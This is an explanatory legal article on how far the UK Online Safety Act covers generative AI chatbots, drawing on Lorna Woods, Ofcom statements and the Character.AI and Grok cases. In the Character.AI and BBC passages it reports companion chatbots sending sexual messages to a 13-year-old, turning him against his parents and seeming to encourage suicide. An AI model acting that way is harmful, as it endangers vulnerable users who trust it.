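# Lorna Woods on whether the Online Safety Act covers generative AI and chatbots

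## Lorna Woods and how the Online Safety Act works

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a UK statute that places safety duties on certain online services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act does not mention generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound on request) or chatbots (programs that use such software to hold a conversation). It covers a particular chatbot only if the service behind it fits one of the Act's definitions, which Parliament wrote for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Lorna Woods, the internet law professor whose work shaped the Act, said in the BBC's *A predator in your home*, a November 2025 article about children and chatbots, that "the law is clear but doesn't match the market." She said it misses some services on which a person talks to a chatbot one-to-one. A 2026 Act, covered in the law firm Stephenson Harwood's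 *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, has since created a power to extend the online safety rules to AI-generated content.

Woods was a solicitor in a technology, media and telecommunications practice in the City of London before she became an academic. She is now emeritus professor at Essex Law School. According to her University of Essex staff profile, *Prof Lorna Woods*, she received an OBE in 2020 for services to internet safety policy, and she chaired an expert group on AI and content moderation for the media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. She advises the Online Safety Act Network, a UK policy group that works on the Act and its enforcement.

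### The duty of care

Woods developed the idea behind the Act with William Perrin, a former adviser to Tony Blair who had been a driving force in creating Ofcom. They made their first notes on the back of a sandwich packet, according to the University of Essex's *Tackling online harms*. In 2016 they had worked together on a private member's bill about malicious communications, prompted by the abuse of women in public life on social media. In February 2018 they began publishing blog posts through Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. In *Internet Harm Reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) proposed that social media platforms should owe their users a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

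In the full version, *Online harm reduction*, published that April, Woods and Perrin (2019) traced the duty of care to the tort of negligence, which lets an injured person sue someone who failed to take reasonable care. They thought negligence alone was a poor remedy for online harm. Courts rarely hold a defendant liable for what third parties do, and they are reluctant to compensate mental injury that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. A single user who sues a large platform also faces heavy costs and knows far less than the company about how the service works.

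Parliament had dealt with similar weaknesses before by writing a duty of care into statute and, in some fields, having a regulator enforce it. The main model for Woods and Perrin was the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it mostly leaves employers to work out how. The settled meaning of that phrase is that an employer need not take a precaution whose cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The 1974 Act also protects people who are not employees but whom the business may affect. Woods and Perrin's proposal copied this, giving the example of a woman whose intimate pictures someone posts on a site she has never joined. Another precedent was the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which requires those who control premises to take reasonable care of their visitors.

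In 2019, Woods and Perrin used the precautionary principle to answer the objection that nobody had shown social media to cause the harms in question, rather than merely correlate with them. They took their version of the principle from a UK government group on risk assessment, which had developed it after the food and science scares of the 1990s. Where there is good reason to believe that harm may occur, and science cannot settle the matter before a decision is due, the activity may go ahead, but "at risk" and under supervision. Woods and Perrin preferred this to a ban and expected it to protect companies from politicians in a moral panic.

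Woods and Perrin proposed regulating how a platform is designed and run rather than individual posts, an approach that one of their chapter titles calls "system not content". Nobody can apply broadcasting-style rules to each post on a large network, and a regulator that tried would be judging individual speech. They also thought it fruitless to debate whether a platform is a publisher, and so answerable for each post, or a mere carrier, which had been the usual argument about regulating social media. They compared a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, a place that a company builds and runs and where the public should be reasonably safe. The company chooses the software, terms of service and staffing that shape what people encounter there, so the regulator would look at those choices. It would agree tests for harm with the company, the company would measure the harm and spend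 money on reducing it, and then everyone would measure again.

The proposal's limits bear on chatbots. A service would qualify if it had a strong two-way or multiway communications component, displayed user-generated content publicly or to a large audience, and was not already subject to detailed content rules, as broadcasters are. Woods and Perrin left the status of search engines undecided, because the information search engines present also results from corporate decisions but their users hardly interact with one another. The proposal excluded private one-to-one messages because of the right to private life. That exclusion concerned messages between people, so it is not evidence of an early view on talking to machines. Woods and Perrin expected any definition to become outdated and called a future-proof one "tricky". They wanted the regulator to write the detailed criteria, consult on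 them and keep the list of services up to date, so that Parliament would not have to fix the details in legislation.

The government quickly adopted the central idea. Its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 proposed a statutory duty of care and an independent regulator to enforce it. Woods and Perrin welcomed it the same day as a "powerful, systems-based proposal" in Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). Carnegie's later evidence to the UK Parliament called it "a variant of the Carnegie model". In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence from November 2026, Sir Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State who produced the White Paper, says that the pair "persuaded me at the time that the duty-of-care approach was right". He thought the alternative, a list of dos and don'ts for platforms,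 would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

### What Parliament enacted

In December 2019, while the government was preparing its legislation, Carnegie UK Trust published a short bill, the *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, to show how little drafting the idea needed. The bill's notes describe a high-level framework and contrast it with "a voluminous Bill of thousands of clauses". The Online Safety Act that Parliament passed has 241 sections and 17 schedules. Shortly before it became law, Carnegie said the government had "partially adopted" the duty of care.

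The most important difference is that the Act has no single duty of care. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) set out one group of duties of care for user-to-user services, another for search services, and separate duties for providers of pornography. The duties in the first two groups also differ by type of content, with separate risk assessments for illegal content and for content harmful to children.

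Woods objected to this last feature while the Bill was still in the Commons. In evidence given in May 2022, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022), she asked for one overarching risk assessment. She argued that assessing risk separately for each type of content is circular, because a company has to know what content it will find before it has looked. She wanted the assessment to start from what the system was doing. She also gave the committee an example of content that the Bill's definitions could miss. Search engines had duties only in relation to "search content", which the Bill defined to exclude advertising. As she read the Bill, someone could target a child with pornography through a search advertisement and the children's safety duty would not apply.

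Her example concerned advertising, but whole services can fall outside the Act in the same way. The general criteria that Woods and Perrin wanted a regulator to interpret and update became definitions in the statute, so a service that fits none of them owes no safety duty under the Act, however risky it may be. Wright's complaint about lists concerned rules of conduct, but it applies rather well to a list of services.

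There are three ways in:

- A user-to-user service is an online service on which one user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared.
- A search service lets people search more than one website or database.
- A provider of pornography publishes pornographic material on its own service, as distinct from hosting what its users upload.

The core duties are similar for services in the first two groups. The provider must assess the risk that people will meet illegal content on the service, take steps to reduce that risk, and give users a way to report content and to complain. It must also have particular regard to freedom of expression and privacy. The law is most demanding about "priority offences", such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and extreme pornography, which companies must act against proactively. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must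 also assess the risks to them and protect them from lawful but harmful material, such as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Providers of pornography must use age verification or age estimation so that children cannot normally reach it. Ofcom writes codes of practice for user-to-user and search services. A company may choose other measures, but if it follows the relevant code, the law treats it as having complied.

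Woodhouse (2026) writes in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the age assurance duties, which keep children away from pornography, at the end of July 2025. Woodhouse expects full implementation only by mid-2027. Ofcom can fine a company in breach up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In some circumstances, Ofcom can also ask a court to restrict the business or block access to the service.

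### Generative AI and the Bill

The Act fits chatbots awkwardly partly because of when its scope was decided. The proposal and the White Paper both date from spring 2019. By December 2020 the government had decided that the law would apply to companies that host user-generated content or let users interact, and to search engines. In March 2022 ministers confirmed the one large addition, pornography that providers publish themselves. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, all three categories were already in the Bill, and the people who drafted them had been thinking about what users do to each other, what search engines turn up and what pornography sites publish.

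This explains how the definitions came to be written, but not quite why they stayed that way. Royal Assent came only on 26 October 2023, almost eleven months after ChatGPT, and Parliament spent much of that time amending the Bill. The issue was also raised during that period. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces a written question from February 2023 on whether ChatGPT and Google's Bard would be in scope. Lord Parkinson, a junior minister, replied that the Bill was "technology-neutral". He added that content from AI bots was in scope "where it interacts with user-generated" content, as quoted in Information Age's *AI chatbots to be subject to UK Online Safety Bill*, whose headline omits that condition. A technology-neutral law can still treat kinds of service differently, and a chatbot whose answers reach only the person who asked may never meet the condition.

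Woods's main statement from this period is about virtual worlds. In June 2023, with the Bill in the House of Lords, Woods and Antoniou (2023), in *The Metaverse and Machine Generated Content*, examined the government's assurance that the "metaverse" was in scope. They asked whether the service is regulated, whether the regime covers that kind of content, and whether the content obliges the provider to do anything. A virtual world in which users meet one another is clearly a regulated service. Whether its content is covered is a harder question, because the Bill was built around user-generated content, and Woods and Antoniou wrote that "content generated by the service without the user is not regulated content". Content that a user introduces with an automated tool, including a bot, still counts as the user's, but scenery that would be there whether or not anyone visited probably does not.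 Woods and Antoniou found the position unclear where a user's action triggers a response that the provider has set in advance.

To show why this might matter, they imagined a virtual school playground for child users set against a strip club with an explicit window display. If the provider's own content broke the criminal law, the provider could be prosecuted, though the case might fail because of the need to prove a state of mind when a machine had produced the material. If the content was harmful but lawful, they found it harder to see how anyone could hold the provider responsible. They ended by asking how far the Bill covered "provider content", whether or not a machine generated it, beyond the part on pornography. Four months before the Bill became law, the article raised the problem of output that comes from the service itself, though it is not about chatbots and can't be treated as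 a ruling on them.

Carnegie UK (2023) sounded more confident that September. It told a Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that the Bill "has been confirmed to cover AI". This was a passing reference to the government's assurance, with no analysis of the definitions, and Woods's name is not on the submission. Carnegie mainly argued that the risk-based approach of the 1974 Act would suit AI too, and that both the companies that develop models and those that build products on them should answer for their choices. It also pointed to laws already in force. In 2018 the government had confirmed that the 1974 Act's duties on those who design or supply articles for use at work apply to AI software, and for "consumer-facing chatbots" Carnegie suggested looking at consumer protection rules.

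## When a chatbot counts as a user-to-user service

Woods and Antoniou, writing about virtual worlds, considered the service first and then its content, and chatbots need the same approach. Section 3 of the Act defines a user-to-user service, but most of the safety duties concern only user-generated content, which is defined in section 55. A chatbot service can therefore be a user-to-user service even if much of what its chatbot writes falls outside section 55.

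### Whether users can encounter each other's content

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service counts as user-to-user if it has a function that allows users to encounter each other's content, even if nobody has used that function. The proportion of content that comes from users does not matter. A chatbot app with a public feed where users could post their conversations would therefore qualify, even if its model wrote nearly everything on the app.

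A service can be user-to-user even if its users don't intend to share their conversations. Lawyers at Winston Taylor, in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), think that conversations with Meta's AI assistant probably met the test once Meta had made them public. They also compare two companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika offers an AI girlfriend that no other user meets, so in their view it is not a user-to-user service, any more than a game whose players never meet. Girlfriend GPT lets users share the characters they make, which seems to make the underlying platform a user-to-user service. Identical conversations on the two services would differ legally only because Girlfriend GPT lets users share characters.

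The Act's duties apply to a user-to-user service only if it also has links with the UK. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. It also has them if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to think its user-generated content poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. The Act exempts some services, such as those whose only user-generated content is email or text messages.

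### Whose content the output is

Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines user-generated content as content that a user has generated on the service, or uploaded or shared there, and that another user can encounter by means of the service. The section exempts a few kinds of content from regulation, including emails, live voice calls between two users and material from recognised news publishers.

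Software complicates the first part, because a person who uses a chatbot to write a post has not written it in the ordinary sense. Section 55(4)(a) still counts content as the user's if it came from "software or an automated tool applied by the user". The internet lawyer Graham Smith, in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, explains that a platform's duties apply to such a post as if the user had personally drafted or drawn it. Winston Taylor's lawyers stress that the test is who applies the tool, not who controls it, so the rule seems to cover people who hire a chatbot from another company.

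Section 55(4)(b) makes some bots users in their own right. A bot counts as a user of a service if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it. An AI account that a hobbyist sets up on a social network to reply to other people's posts would meet both conditions, so its replies would be user-generated content. An assistant that the network itself runs would not count as a user, because the provider controls it. But a chatbot that is not a user may still be a tool that a user has applied, since the Act's general definition of "automated tool" includes bots, as Smith notes.

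A company can therefore run a regulated service on which some of the chatbot's output is unregulated. Suppose a site lets friends talk to its own chatbot both as a group and individually. The group chat makes the whole site a user-to-user service, but what the chatbot tells one person in private is still not user-generated content, because no other user can encounter it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), a statement of 3 February, confirms that even where a chatbot is in scope, "this does not mean that all content they generate will be regulated".

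How much this limits the provider's duties is less clear. Winston Taylor's lawyers accept that a risk assessment might have to take account of the chatbot's existence, but they doubt that this leads to content the provider must act on. They point out that on a user-to-user service the Act's definitions of illegal content and of content harmful to children cover only regulated user-generated content. But one of the duties in section 10 is worded more broadly. The provider must manage the risk of someone using the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence, and this duty covers the design and operation of the service as well as the content on it. That gives Ofcom some room to ask a regulated service about its chatbot's design even where a particular answer is not user-generated content.

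### Ofcom's open letter

Ofcom set out its reading of the Act on 8 November 2024, before any of the safety duties had taken effect, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). One of the two incidents that prompted the letter was the death of Sewell Setzer, whom it does not name. Setzer, a 14-year-old American, had spent hours talking to a version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters. According to the BBC, his mother, Megan Garcia, found romantic and explicit messages after he took his own life, and she believes that they encouraged his suicidal thoughts. She sued the company, which denied the allegations, and the case settled in January 2026.

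Ofcom had learned of the other incident only the week before. Users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly Russell was 14 when she died by suicide after seeing harmful content online. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023.

In its letter, Ofcom says a site or app is a user-to-user service if it includes a chatbot whose text, images or videos users can share with other users. Its example is a group chat in which several people talk to a chatbot at once. This applies whether the chatbot is the main product or a small part of a social network. A site is also a user-to-user service if people can create their own chatbots on it, which Ofcom calls "user chatbots", and make them available to others. Ofcom gives the example of services with tools for making chatbots that imitate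 real or fictional people and a library where others can find them. It says anything a user chatbot produces is user-generated content and therefore regulated.

The Act treats AI-generated material that users share on a user-to-user service the same as material a person made. A deepfake used in a fraud is legally the same as any other fraudulent post, whether the user made it on the platform or brought it from elsewhere. The letter also covers chatbots that search the web or can produce pornography, which fall under other parts of the Act.

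Ofcom urged companies in these positions to start preparing. They would have to finish their first illegal content risk assessment by mid-March 2025. Ofcom listed helpful measures from its draft codes, including a named person accountable for compliance, well-resourced moderation, age checks and simple ways to complain. These are measures for platforms that host other people's posts. Winston Taylor's lawyers consider takedown and complaints systems "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots.

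The letter did not change the law, and Ofcom presented it as a reminder of what the Act already regulated. Gemma Erskine, a technology lawyer, called it a "valuable reminder" in Pinsent Masons' *Online Safety Act duties cover gen-AI and chatbots, Ofcom confirms*. Ofcom's reading of the Act matters in practice because Ofcom decides whom to investigate, but a court could disagree. Neither Woods nor the Online Safety Act Network appears to have published a direct response. A year later, Woods told the BBC that the Act misses some one-to-one services, but she was talking about the Act as a whole and did not mention the letter.

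In April 2025 Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused", according to LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns* (2025). That November, Ofcom's Mark Bunting said its approach remained "case by case", and Figueiredo (2025), reporting for the news service MLex, wrote that the regulator had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area.

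### Character.AI and the characters its users make

Character.AI closely fits the letter's description of user chatbots, because users write characters that other users can find and talk to. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) describes how Meetali Jain, a lawyer who works on chatbot harms, logged in after Setzer's death and found several characters based on him, open to any user. She thought the voice of the one she spoke to was "eerily similar". The law is the same however distressing a character is. Ofcom told the BBC that it believed the Act should cover Character.AI, and it has good grounds under section 3, since users can encounter characters that other users have made.

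It is harder to say whether the Act also covers what those characters write. Ofcom says that all of it is user-generated content. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026), a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, calls that statement "questionable". The second part of the definition requires that another user be able to encounter the content, and Rei-Anderson argues that other users would not normally see a person's exchange with a chatbot.

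Ofcom did not explain its reasoning, but it could rely on the wording of section 55. Suppose Alice creates a character and Ben talks to it. If the character is a tool that Alice applied, its messages are Alice's content, and Ben is another user who encounters them. If Ben applied the tool by typing to it, the messages are Ben's content and no other user sees them. Section 55 does not settle who applied the tool. Alice wrote the character's persona, Ben's messages prompted each answer, and Character.AI runs the model that generated it.

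Treating the character as a user in its own right would avoid the problem, but only if Character.AI does not control it. Rei-Anderson notes that companies can shape a chatbot's behaviour through hidden settings, default instructions, usage limits and automatic moderation. A company that does all this to every character on its site would struggle to show that it lacks control, and a character it controls would fall outside the bot rule.

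The dispute is about the character's messages. Its name, picture and description are plainly content that one user made and others can encounter, so an imitation of a dead child can be regulated as an entry in the library even if its conversations can't be. But the messages often cause the harm. The BBC also interviewed a British mother whose 13-year-old son talked to a Character.AI chatbot from October 2023 to June 2024. It told him that it loved him, criticised his parents, sent him sexual messages, encouraged him to run away and seemed to suggest suicide. Those conversations took place before the safety duties began. If the same thing happened now with a character that another user had made, the Act would cover the messages according to Ofcom's letter, but probably not on Rei-Anderson's reading.

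Ofcom's position became less clear in February 2026, when it wrote that the user-to-user and search duties do not cover a one-to-one exchange with a chatbot that involves neither searching the internet nor sharing with other users. It did not mention user chatbots, so it may have meant only chatbots that companies supply themselves. Rei-Anderson finds the tone of the 2024 letter "notably more expansive". The question now matters less for children in practice, because Character.AI announced in late 2025 that under-18s would no longer be able to talk directly to its chatbots.

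### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can be used inside the social network X or as a standalone chatbot, and the Act treats the two very differently. In late 2025, users were reported to be using Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom contacted X in early January 2026, found its response unsatisfactory and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it had restricted Grok's editing of images of real people.

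X is a user-to-user service whether or not it has a chatbot. The investigation concerned whether its provider had assessed the risk of illegal images, taken proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering them, removed them swiftly and kept pornography away from children. Simmons & Simmons' lawyers regard Grok within X as "clearly in scope", because its images can be posted where others see them. They add that the investigation would not cover the making of the images, since the relevant offence was not yet in force and was not a priority offence under the Act.

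In its February statement, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images with the standalone version because of the way the Act relates to chatbots. It was still examining whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, a separate duty that does not depend on users sharing anything. A person could therefore request the same illegal image from both versions of the chatbot, and Ofcom could pursue the company under the illegal content duties for only one of them.

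Even on X, lawyers disagree about some of Grok's output. Ofcom, Smith and Simmons & Simmons agree that an image a user makes with Grok and then posts is the user's content. But Grok also has an account on X, and City AM's *Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act* reports that some of the images were visible in public threads. When the platform's own chatbot posts a reply in public, other users can encounter it, but it is uncertain whether a user generated it.

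Winston Taylor's lawyers write that the output of accounts the provider controls is not user-generated content, whether chatbots or people operate them, and they apply this to Meta's accounts on Instagram. The best opposing argument is that if asking a chatbot for a picture counts as "applying" an automated tool, section 55(4)(a) makes the picture the user's, regardless of who controls the tool. This seems the more natural reading when a user supplies a photograph and an instruction, but it seems weaker when a chatbot joins a conversation unprompted.

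Section 55 also defines "provider content", but that definition does not settle the question. It includes content published by means of an automated tool that the provider makes available on the service, which sounds like a built-in chatbot. But its only purpose is to identify the comments and reviews about a provider's own content that the Act leaves unregulated. It also does not apply to user-generated content, so one must still decide whether the user applied the tool.

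Ofcom names X Internet Unlimited Company as the provider of X and xAI as the provider of standalone Grok. If xAI controlled the Grok account and was not acting on behalf of X's provider, the account could itself be a user under the bot rule, and its public replies would be regulated content. The rule would not apply if xAI was acting on that provider's behalf. The wording therefore allows the duty to protect people from an image to depend on the arrangements between two of Musk's companies, which would be an odd result.

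The investigation has not answered these questions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October 2026, lists the case as open and narrows it to the duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that in some circumstances accounts without a verified adult age could still reach pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom then stopped pursuing the children's duties without making findings on them, but kept the option of returning to them. It had not announced a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against the company, and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

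Part of the delay comes from uncertainty about the facts rather than the law. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs on 20 October that until the investigation began, Ofcom did not know what Grok had done to produce the images (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). A decision against X might still leave the status of chatbot replies open, because Ofcom could find a breach based only on users' own posts if they had reposted enough of the images.

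### Whether a chatbot's output can be illegal content

Content that passes both tests triggers the illegal content duties only if it amounts to an offence, and many offences require a state of mind. Woods and Antoniou saw this difficulty for prosecutors dealing with machine-made scenery, and platforms face it too when deciding what to take down. Winston Taylor's lawyers explain that the Act allows for a bot's output to amount to an offence but does not specify how a bot could have the necessary intention, or whether to look to its user or provider instead. They suggest that intent is easier to attribute when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when a model produces answers nobody predicted. If nobody has the required state of mind, the content is not illegal content, and the illegal content duties do not require the platform to remove it.

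This problem does not arise for material harmful to children, because there the Act's rules depend on the effect on the child, regardless of who or what produced the material. It matters less when a person has plainly requested an illegal image and posted it. It is most serious when, for example, a chatbot encourages a user to take their own life without being asked to.

Rei-Anderson also questions whether a provider would have to assess the language model behind its chatbot. The risk assessment duties require companies to consider the algorithms their services use and how easily, quickly and widely content may spread. The Act uses the word "algorithm" 22 times without defining it. The term could cover a language model, but Rei-Anderson thinks it more likely means the systems that choose what people see in a feed, because the duties refer to spreading content. Under that narrower meaning,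 a company could examine how a harmful message travels between users and pay little attention to why its model wrote it.

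## Search, pornography and the one-to-one chatbots left outside

A chatbot whose conversations never reach another user can still come under the Act. If it searches the web for its answers, it may be a search service. If it can make pornography, its provider must keep children away from that material.

### Chatbots that search the web

Section 229 of the Act defines a search engine as a service or function that lets people search more than one website or database. A search service is an internet service that is a search engine or includes one. A shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own help pages would fail this test, while a chatbot that can search the web would seem to pass it. Lawyers at Taylor Wessing, in an earlier version of Winston Taylor's analysis, call the definition "somewhat circular" because it defines a search engine as something that lets people search. They think its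 main purpose is to separate general search from the search box on a single website.

In its 2024 letter, Ofcom applied the definition to AI tools that change or add to the results of an existing search engine, and to standalone tools that fetch live results. A chatbot that answers a health question by drawing on advice websites and patient forums would qualify. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in December 2025, repeated that an AI service is a search service if it "searches the live internet", according to Parallel Parliament. The word "live" matters because a trained language model can write an answer without looking anything up, even though much of the text it learned from came from the web.

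ChatGPT probably falls within the Act because of its live search function. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can all search the web, and concludes that many existing chatbots are within the Act. Taylor Wessing's lawyers say only that ChatGPT's search function could be a search engine. In a Lords debate on 27 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Viscount Colville of Culross quoted an Ofcom paper saying that the definition applies to "some (though not all)" AI search tools.

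The search duties may not apply to a chatbot company that gets its results from somebody else's search engine. Taylor Wessing's lawyers ask whether such a company controls the search function or is only a customer of it. If it is only a customer, it may not be the provider of a search service.

If ChatGPT is a search service, it is unclear which of its answers the duties cover. The Act defines search results as content presented to a user "by operation of the search engine" in response to a search request. Colville told the Lords there was doubt about whether an answer is still in scope when an AI has rewritten what it found. Taylor Wessing's lawyers think the definition is not limited to copies of other people's material, so a summary that a model writes from several web pages could be a search result. They add that the Act limits illegal content to user-generated content on user-to-user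 services, but not on search services. The chatbot's own words can therefore count as illegal content, if a machine's output can amount to an offence at all.

Answers drawn only from the model's training are harder to classify. On a narrow reading, the search engine is only the function that consults the web, so a reply ChatGPT gives without searching is not a search result. On a broad reading, the whole chatbot is the search engine and every reply to a question is a search result. The narrow reading fits the wording better, as well as the emphasis that Ofcom and ministers place on live search. But it means that the duties could apply to a dangerous answer if the chatbot searched the web, and not to the same answer if it didn't.

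In November 2025, the government was asked how the Act applies to chatbot conversations "where an online search has not been conducted". Lloyd replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), that the Act regulates chatbots that let users share content with one another and chatbots that search live websites. This describes which services are in scope, but does not settle whether the Act covers an answer that a chatbot able to search gives without searching.

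### Pornography, but not in writing

The pornography duty requires highly effective age assurance, and it applies even if a chatbot shows an explicit image to only one adult in private. Ofcom considered investigating standalone Grok under this duty.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer published on 18 December, lists pornographic images, video and audio as the material that triggers the pornography duty, but not text. This matches section 79 of the Act, which excludes content that consists only of text. A chatbot that writes explicit role-play therefore needs no age check under this duty unless it also produces pictures or sound. The sexual messages that a chatbot sent to the 13-year-old British boy in the BBC's article were written, so the duty would not have covered them. The position might differ if a companion chatbot read the same words aloud, because Ofcom's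 list includes audio.

The duty is also limited to children's access to pornography. It does not require the provider to assess whether its chatbot encourages suicide or helps with fraud. When a minister or regulator says the Act covers a chatbot, the provider may have to meet the full set of safety duties or only put an age check on the chatbot's images.

### The chatbots left outside

According to Ofcom's explainer, a chatbot is not subject to regulation if it meets all three of these conditions: it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The third condition is unclear because Ofcom does not explain whether a chatbot "cannot" generate pornography if its maker has blocked such requests but users find ways round the block. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom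 publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) concludes that many standalone chatbots will fall outside the Act.

In November 2025, a month before the explainer appeared, Woods told the BBC that the law "is clear but doesn't match the market". In her view, the problem was the one-to-one chatbot services that it doesn't cover.

Woods thinks people can tell what the Act covers, but that it doesn't cover the right things. She complained that the law "doesn't catch all services" of this kind, which means it could still cover some one-to-one services. That is consistent with Ofcom's explainer, under which a private chatbot with live search is covered and one without it may not be. But the BBC quotes only two sentences from her on the point, and neither mentions a specific chatbot or any of the three tests, so they don't show what she thinks about ChatGPT or about answers that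 come only from a model's training.

The market has grown since Woods spoke. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Companionship is the use that worries parents most, and the Act's definitions fit it worst because a person looking for it may have no reason to share the conversation or search the web.

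### Officials who disagreed about coverage

The BBC article that quotes Woods takes a different view, saying that nobody can be sure exactly what the rules cover until there is a test case. In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, the suicide prevention charity Samaritans has asked the government to urgently publish clarification about chatbots. Ofcom's Mark Bunting has not removed the doubt with his description of the regulator's approach, which Figueiredo (2025) reported in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* a few days after the BBC published Woods's remarks.

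MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked Bunting about this in April 2025. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he said that chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act". The chair, Chi Onwurah, then suggested that large language models such as ChatGPT did not fit any of the categories of system that the Act regulates. Bunting agreed, adding that the Act would capture their output if someone shared it. He also agreed when Onwurah said that this seemed to be a large gap.

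Later in the same session Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a technology minister, told the committee that the Act "does cover generative AI" because it is technology-neutral. When Onwurah pressed her on ChatGPT, she said that services must qualify under the Act's definitions, but many AI-generated posts qualify because of how people share them. Talitha Rowland, an official in her department, listed the sharing, search and pornography tests and conceded that the coverage was "not totally comprehensive".

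In *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (July 2025), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained of apparent "contradiction and confusion" between regulators and government. The evidence on chatbots is less contradictory than that suggests. Bunting and Jones both thought the Act applies to AI output when people share it, and Rowland's list matched Ofcom's letter. Bunting and Jones disagreed more clearly about misinformation. Jones said Ofcom's codes on illegal content and on children covered it, whereas Bunting said the Act had no general provision for it.

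Ofcom was not entirely consistent, however. When Bunting agreed that ChatGPT fitted none of the categories, he left out live search, which Ofcom's letter had covered five months earlier. The committee's report also confuses the tests by equating search services with "Category 2A", a label for general search services with more than 7 million UK users. A chatbot with far fewer users can still be a search service.

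A second extract from Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* covers the Lords debate in November 2025. Lord Bethell thanked Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, for the reassurance that the Act captured all chatbots, and asked for Ofcom to confirm it in writing. Hanson answered that in his assessment "the vast majority of chatbots are captured". When Colville raised Replika, which creates a companion for a single user, Hanson said he would consider the comments.

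Hanson may be right if one counts users. Colville told the Lords that 32% of under-18s use Google's Gemini and 31% use Snapchat's My AI, but only 2% of children aged nine to 17 have used Replika. Gemini can search the web, and My AI is part of a social app. But the Act does not cover every conversation on a service that is in scope. My AI's private replies to a child are not user-generated content, so "the vast majority of chatbots" could be in scope while a large share of their output is not. The government has since accepted that there is a gap. Pinsent Masons reported that the government referred to "chatbots not currently in scope of the Online Safety Act" when it announced an amendment to address the gap.

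Woods and the people who find the law unclear can both be right. The definitions clearly exclude a private chatbot with no search and no explicit images, and Ofcom and RPC's lawyers agree. A "case by case" approach does not show that a law is vague, because a regulator has to check each product's features before applying even a precise definition. But the definitions leave it unclear whether an answer generated without a search counts as a search result, and what happens when a company uses another firm's search engine. If Woods meant that the law is clear on those points too, she overstated it. A court could settle them, but extending the Act to a chatbot that meets none of the tests would take a change in the law.

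### A companion app that adds features

Suppose a company launches a companion app with UK users. The company supplies each user with one companion. The companion writes text and has no access to the web, and users cannot see each other's conversations. The app meets none of the tests, so the Act places no safety duties on the company, even if the companion writes sexual messages or encourages a user to harm themselves.

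The company then adds a public library where users can publish characters for others to talk to. This makes the app a user-to-user service, so the company must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. If children are likely to use the app, the company must also assess the risks to them. The characters' names, pictures and descriptions are user-generated content. Ofcom would also treat everything the characters write as user-generated content, though Rei-Anderson disputes this, as with Character.AI. The original companion's private messages remain outside those content duties, because the company supplies the companion and no other user can encounter what it writes.

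Next, the company lets the original companion search the web. Taylor Wessing's lawyers explain that a user-to-user service with a search engine is a "combined service" and also owes the search duties. Suppose a user asks the companion about sleeping pills. If it consults several websites, its reply is probably a search result, even though the exchange is private. If it answers from training alone, the reply is probably not a search result on the narrow reading. The company might also argue that it does not control the search engine it uses.

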